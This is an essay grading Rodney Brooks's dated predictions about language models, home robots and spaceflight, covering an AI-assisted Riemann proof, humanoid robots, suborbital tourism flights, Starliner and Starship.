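In the AI part of the 2022 scorecard, Brooks wrote that there was "something going on" in large language models, but nothing as astounding or important as people imagined. This was his most important judgement in that part, though it was not a dated prediction.

He was wrong about this. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next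 day, after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with his own computer checks ("Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Some people in 2021 certainly expected too much of GPT-3, but hardly any of them expected such a proof within five years.

The result shows how much a system can do without solving the grounding problem. It does not refute Brooks's argument about grounding, because mathematics is a favourable case: a proof doesn't require knowledge of physical objects such as cups or tables.

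He was right that people could not rely on what the models told them. He later described asking ChatGPT how to adapt a compiler, a program that translates code, to a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions with plausible names for functions that did not exist. The newest models still make similar errors. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", the testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in the firm's AA-Omniscience test.

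Brooks gave a more useful account of the problem in January 2026, when he predicted that developers would surround language models with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in". He also praised the rapid improvement of coding assistants. The Riemann proof fits his prediction. Mathematicians could accept 17 million lines from a system that sometimes makes things up because a separate program had checked every line.

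### Robots in the home

Brooks has more direct experience with home robots than with language models. His company iRobot introduced the Roomba in September 2002 for about $200 and had sold around 35 million by January 2022. But a Roomba stays on one flat floor and sits too low to see most of what matters to people in a house. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a robot able to handle steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture would appear no earlier than 2026 as a lab demonstration, 2030 as an expensive product and 2035 as an affordable one.

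In 2021 Amazon announced Astro, a wheeled home robot. Brooks had tried it before the announcement and was impressed by how it made its own maps. Software for simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) builds a map and works out the robot's position on it at the same time, because each depends on the other. It does this by matching what the sensors detect from one moment to the next. Astro could make a usable map of an unfamiliar place within minutes, without human help.

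A camera on a mast let the robot see up to table height, but it could not manage steps and mostly avoided clutter. Brooks called it a necessary step towards his goal and declined to guess whether it would sell. A year later he wrote that it did not seem to have taken off.

In July 2026 Brooks said that no lab had yet demonstrated the robot he had described. He dismissed videos of humanoid robots as theatre, filmed on movie sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around.

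That description does not fit all the work in the field. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published *π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization*, which describes two-armed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms without a remote operator, in real homes that were not in the training data. However, the robots had wheels, and the tests did not include steps.

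1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried one that month, a remote operator controlled it throughout. Brooks criticized the industry for this reliance on operators in January 2026, writing that every company's current plan for humanoids in customers' homes involved a remote human operator.

Neither robot met the 2018 description, so his NET 2026 date for a lab demonstration was correct. In January 2026 he also excluded small four-legged robots, some of which can climb stairs, because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful in a home. That exclusion is reasonable for a household product, but the 2018 prediction was only that the robot would get around.

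In July he added that his product dates of 2030 and 2035 were "in real danger", again treating the earliest possible date as the date he expected.

Most of his other robotics predictions have also held, largely because progress has been slow.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Brooks's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open; suction grippers are much better, hands with fingers are not |
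| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | NET 2028 | Graded correct early; no reliable demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Graded correct early; no plausible demonstration |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
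| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

Brooks's emphasis on the physical world has held up well here. In January 2026 he argued that developers were training robots as if they were video game characters and neglecting forces and inertia. A person helping someone out of bed constantly adjusts to the other person's weight and balance, and a robot cannot learn that from pictures alone. Suction grippers improved because they avoid much of this difficulty. Once a robot has chosen where to place the cup, the soft plastic bends to fit the object and the vacuum holds it.

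The mouse prediction will be the next hard one to judge. Brooks used "ongoing existence" to mean that no day would repeat another, and in 2018 he said he would need a whole new blog post to explain the idea. An assistant that remembers last week's conversations already meets part of that description, but he has not said which abilities of a mouse it would also need.

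## Spaceflight: the first tourist flights of 2021 and the predictions they tested

For a few minutes on 11 December 2021, 19 people were weightless in space at once, and eight of them were not professional astronauts. Six of the 19 were in a capsule that Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, had launched from Texas. China's Tiangong station had a crew of three. The International Space Station had a crew of seven and three visitors: the Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa, his publicist and a Russian cosmonaut.

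Brooks put this count near the top of the January 2022 scorecard. In his other two fields he had mostly recorded things that had not happened, but in space, people had begun to pay for suborbital flights, and as many tourists had gone into orbit in 2021 as in all previous years.

### Five suborbital flights

Virgin Galactic's spaceplane hangs beneath a carrier aircraft, drops away at about 15 km, fires its rocket for about a minute and glides back to a runway. Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket needs no pilot. Its capsule separates near the top of the flight and comes down on parachutes.

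| Date in 2021 | Company | People on board | Peak altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Virgin Galactic | Two pilots | 89 km |
| 11 July | Virgin Galactic | Two pilots, the founder Richard Branson and three employees | 86 km |
| 20 July | Blue Origin | Jeff Bezos, his brother Mark, Wally Funk and Oliver Daemen | 107 km |
| 13 October | Blue Origin | Four | Above 100 km |
| 11 December | Blue Origin | Six | Above 100 km |

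Brooks wrote that both Virgin Galactic flights reached a bit less than 90 km, which agrees with the company's figures of 55.45 miles for the May flight (Virgin Galactic, 2021) and 53.5 miles for the July flight (Virgin Galactic, 2021). Live Science's *Blue Origin record-breaking rocket launch just brought Jeff Bezos to space* gives 107 km for Blue Origin's first crewed flight. Foust's *Will suborbital space tourism take a suborbital trajectory?* gives that flight's duration as ten minutes and ten seconds.

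Everyone on Branson's flight was from Virgin Galactic, so nobody had bought a ticket. The company announced on 1 July that he would fly, after Bezos had made his own plans public, and Branson flew nine days before Bezos.

The first paying passenger flew with Bezos. An anonymous bidder had won the fourth seat at auction for $28 million but had a scheduling conflict, according to *Jeff Bezos launches into space on Blue Origin's 1st astronaut flight*. Daemen, an 18-year-old Dutch student, went instead. Blue Origin called him the first commercial astronaut to purchase a ticket, though his father had paid for it, according to collectSPACE's *Jeff Bezos launches on Blue Origin's first New Shepard crewed flight* (2021).

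Brooks estimated that customers paid for six of the 14 seats on Blue Origin's three flights. He did not name the paying customers, but his grades would be the same if he had missed one or two.

### Where space begins

Whether Branson went to space depends on the definition. He passed the 50 miles (80 km) that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires for a spaceflight, but not the 100 km Kármán line that the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale uses (collectSPACE, 2021). The atmosphere has no sharp upper edge. As the air thins, an aircraft must fly faster to get enough lift, and the Kármán line is meant to mark the height where it would have to fly at orbital speed. The exact height depends on the aircraft, and 100 km is a convenient round number.

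Brooks gave the altitudes without choosing a boundary for space, but one of his green grades depends on that choice. He got it for predicting a private suborbital flight by the end of 2018, based on Virgin Galactic's flight that December, which reached only about 83 km. If space begins at 100 km, no private company made a crewed suborbital flight into space between 2004 and Bezos's flight in July 2021, so the prediction was too optimistic by two and a half years. The American definition, which puts the boundary at about 80 km, is fair to use because Brooks had not specified an altitude, but the flight exceeded it by only about 3 km.

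He also wrote that Virgin Galactic had made three crewed flights above 100 km in 2004. There were three such flights, but they were made by SpaceShipOne, which Burt Rutan's company Scaled Composites built with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Branson watched it win the Ansari X-Prize that year (NASASpaceflight, 2021). Virgin Galactic flies its successor, SpaceShipTwo, so Brooks was wrong to imply that the company had flown higher in 2004 than in 2021. In January 2025 he made another mistake in the company's favour, writing that all sixty seats it had filled since 2018 had crossed the Kármán line.

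### A few handfuls of customers

In the text of the 2022 scorecard, Brooks said he had predicted that "a few handfuls" of paying suborbital customers would fly no earlier than 2022. The table in the same post gives the date as 2020, as does his original 2018 table. The date for the next prediction in the table is 2022, so he probably read the wrong row.

Brooks was correct with either date. Only customers who flew before 2020 could have falsified the actual prediction, and there were none, so the six paid seats of 2021 did not affect it. With a 2022 date they would have counted, but six people are barely more than one handful. The mistake makes the forecast look better than it was, because a 2022 date would have held through the first year of suborbital tourism, while the actual date had passed before the first customer flew.

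In January 2023 Brooks counted three more Blue Origin flights, on which perhaps 14 of the 18 passengers had paid, and wrote "Not quite there yet." But adding the six earlier paying customers makes 20, or four handfuls of five. The predicted event therefore happened in 2022, unless he meant customers in a single year, a condition that is not in the 2018 wording.

### More than one flight a week

Brooks also predicted that suborbital flights would reach a "regular sub weekly cadence" no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. That means more than one flight a week, or more than 52 a year. He counted four in 2021, apparently leaving out the May flight because it carried only pilots, and the annual total stayed far below 52 in later years.

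| Year | Virgin Galactic | Blue Origin | Crewed flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2022 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2023 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2024 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2025 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Brooks (2024) reported seven Virgin Galactic flights in 2023, but a year later he reported a total of twelve since December 2018, which allows for only six in 2023.

Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024, then paused to build new vehicles that it planned to start testing in late 2026. In late 2025, Blue Origin announced new vehicles, a possible second launch site and a goal of weekly flights, which Brooks thought in January 2026 it might reach in 2028. At the end of that month, the company paused its suborbital flights for two years to concentrate on landing astronauts on the Moon.

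In July 2026 Brooks conceded that his BY 2026 date for weekly flights had been too optimistic. He had introduced that part of the post by saying that unexpected events guaranteed the prediction was correct. He was right that weekly flights would not begin before 2022, but they were not going to begin by 2026.

The 2026 date was already very unlikely to be met before Blue Origin's pause, though Brooks presented the pause as the unexpected event that ruled it out. Blue Origin would have needed to make more than seven times as many flights in 2026 as in 2025, and Brooks had written in January 2025 that 2026 was "looking impossible".

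Brooks's comments from January 2022 explain the failure better. He doubted that enough people would pay for about five minutes of weightlessness, which cost more per minute than a trip to orbit. He added that both companies had much bigger ambitions in space and might lose interest in these flights if demand or profits were too low. Blue Origin did turn to something bigger, although it said it had enough customers to fly every week.

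### Paid flights to orbit

Reaching orbit is much harder than making a suborbital flight, because the spacecraft must travel sideways at nearly 8 km per second to keep from falling back to Earth. Between 2001 and 2009, Russia sold seats on its Soyuz spacecraft to seven tourists, one of whom flew twice. The sales then stopped, and in 2018 Brooks predicted that regular orbital flights for paying customers would come no earlier than 2027.

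Three paid flights took off in the last four months of 2021. In September the businessman Jared Isaacman paid for all four seats on a SpaceX flight and spent almost three days in space with three guests. In October a Soyuz took a Russian actor and a director to the ISS to shoot scenes for a film, and in December another took Maezawa and his publicist. Each Soyuz visit lasted 12 days. Brooks called the three flights "definitely an uptick in activity" but left the prediction open.

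The increase did not last. There was one paid flight in 2022, one in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. Four of these six were trips to the ISS by Axiom, which buys the launches from SpaceX and pays NASA to use the station. In July 2026 Brooks graded his prediction correct six months early, because Axiom had no flight in 2026 and Isaacman, who had paid for another flight in 2024, was now running NASA.

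This is the most debatable of his space grades, because he never defined "regular". Axiom flew once a year for four years, which a critic could reasonably call regular, in which case NET 2027 was too pessimistic. Brooks replied that most of its passengers were astronauts from countries without their own rockets, so this was not exactly tourism. But the prediction was about paying customers, which can include governments.

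Brooks's 2018 comment that Russia had made "only 8 such flights" is a better defence. Those flights came about once a year, so he evidently did not consider annual flights regular when he made the prediction. If all the paid flights count, though, there were nine in the five years from 2021, about twice the Russian rate. The green grade is defensible, but less clear than he made it sound.

### Boeing's capsule

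After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA paid SpaceX and Boeing to develop capsules to carry its astronauts. Both companies planned to fly people in 2018. Brooks predicted that one would fly people between 2019 and 2021, and that a second would follow by 2022. SpaceX launched its first crew, Bob Behnken and Doug Hurley, on 30 May 2020.

Software faults kept Boeing's Starliner from reaching the ISS on an uncrewed test flight in December 2019. Before a second attempt in August 2021, engineers found faulty valves and took it off the launch pad. By January 2022 NASA had moved astronauts from Starliner's first two crews to other missions, and Brooks thought a crewed flight that year was unlikely.

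The repeat test succeeded in May 2022, but no crew flew that year. In January 2023 Brooks graded his BY 2022 date "too optimistic", the first time he had given any of his predictions that grade in full.

Starliner finally carried two astronauts, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams, to the ISS in June 2024. Several thrusters failed on the way, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. Wilmore and Williams, who had planned to stay for about a week, returned on a SpaceX capsule after nine months. By January 2026 Boeing was preparing for another uncrewed test of Starliner.

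The launch came in June 2024, about a year and a half after Brooks's date of the end of 2022. He later overstated his error, writing that he was off by three years. Boeing missed its own date by about six years, so Brooks's forecast, though wrong, would have been much more useful to anyone planning around the launch.

### Starship, the Moon and Mars

SpaceX had also said that it would send two paying customers around the Moon in late 2018 on its Falcon Heavy rocket. Brooks predicted that this would happen no earlier than 2020. During 2018 the company postponed the trip to 2023, with Maezawa as the customer, and moved it to Starship, a larger rocket still in development.

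Starship has two stages, and SpaceX intends to land and reuse both. In May 2021 a prototype of the upper stage landed without exploding, after several earlier ones had exploded. The much larger first stage had not flown by January 2022. Brooks thought Maezawa's Moon trip was becoming unlikely to happen in 2023, since Maezawa would want to see the rocket return safely from the Moon before boarding.

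Musk had told employees in November 2021 that SpaceX risked bankruptcy unless Starship flew at least once every two weeks in 2022. Brooks pointed out that the company's existing rocket, the Falcon 9, had taken ten years to reach that rate. Starship did not fly in 2022, and both of its flights in 2023 ended in explosions. Maezawa cancelled his contract in 2024. By January 2026 Starship had flown 11 times but had never put anything into orbit.

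Brooks was right to be sceptical of SpaceX's new rocket, but he did not foresee how often the older Falcon 9 would fly. Falcon launches, including those of the Falcon Heavy, rose from 31 in 2021 to 134 in 2024. His 2018 list included no prediction about the Falcon 9's launch rate, and in January 2026 he wrote that this growth had surprised him.

His Mars predictions also depended on Starship. In January 2025 he was able to grade his NET 2026 date for landing cargo on Mars correct a year early. A spacecraft can reach Mars with little fuel only if it launches around the time Earth catches up with Mars. Earth orbits the Sun in one year and Mars in about 1.88, so this happens every 1/(1 − 1/1.88) years, or about 26 months. One such window had just closed without a launch, so no cargo could arrive in 2025.

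The same list includes two ideas for travel on Earth that Brooks did not expect to see before 2050. One was rocket flights between distant places in about an hour, and that prediction remains open. The other was the hyperloop, a system of passenger pods moving at high speed through tubes with most of the air removed. Brooks graded the hyperloop prediction correct in January 2024, after the company Hyperloop One shut down, although 26 years remained and another company could still try to build one.

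Two dated space predictions remain. Brooks predicted that people would reach Mars and use cargo already there no earlier than 2032, and that a permanent colony would exist no earlier than 2036. He now doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040 or settle there before 2050, and he thinks no published plan would protect a crew on the journey. He calls his original dates "wildly optimistic" but expects to mark both predictions correct when those years arrive, since each gives only the earliest date for the event.
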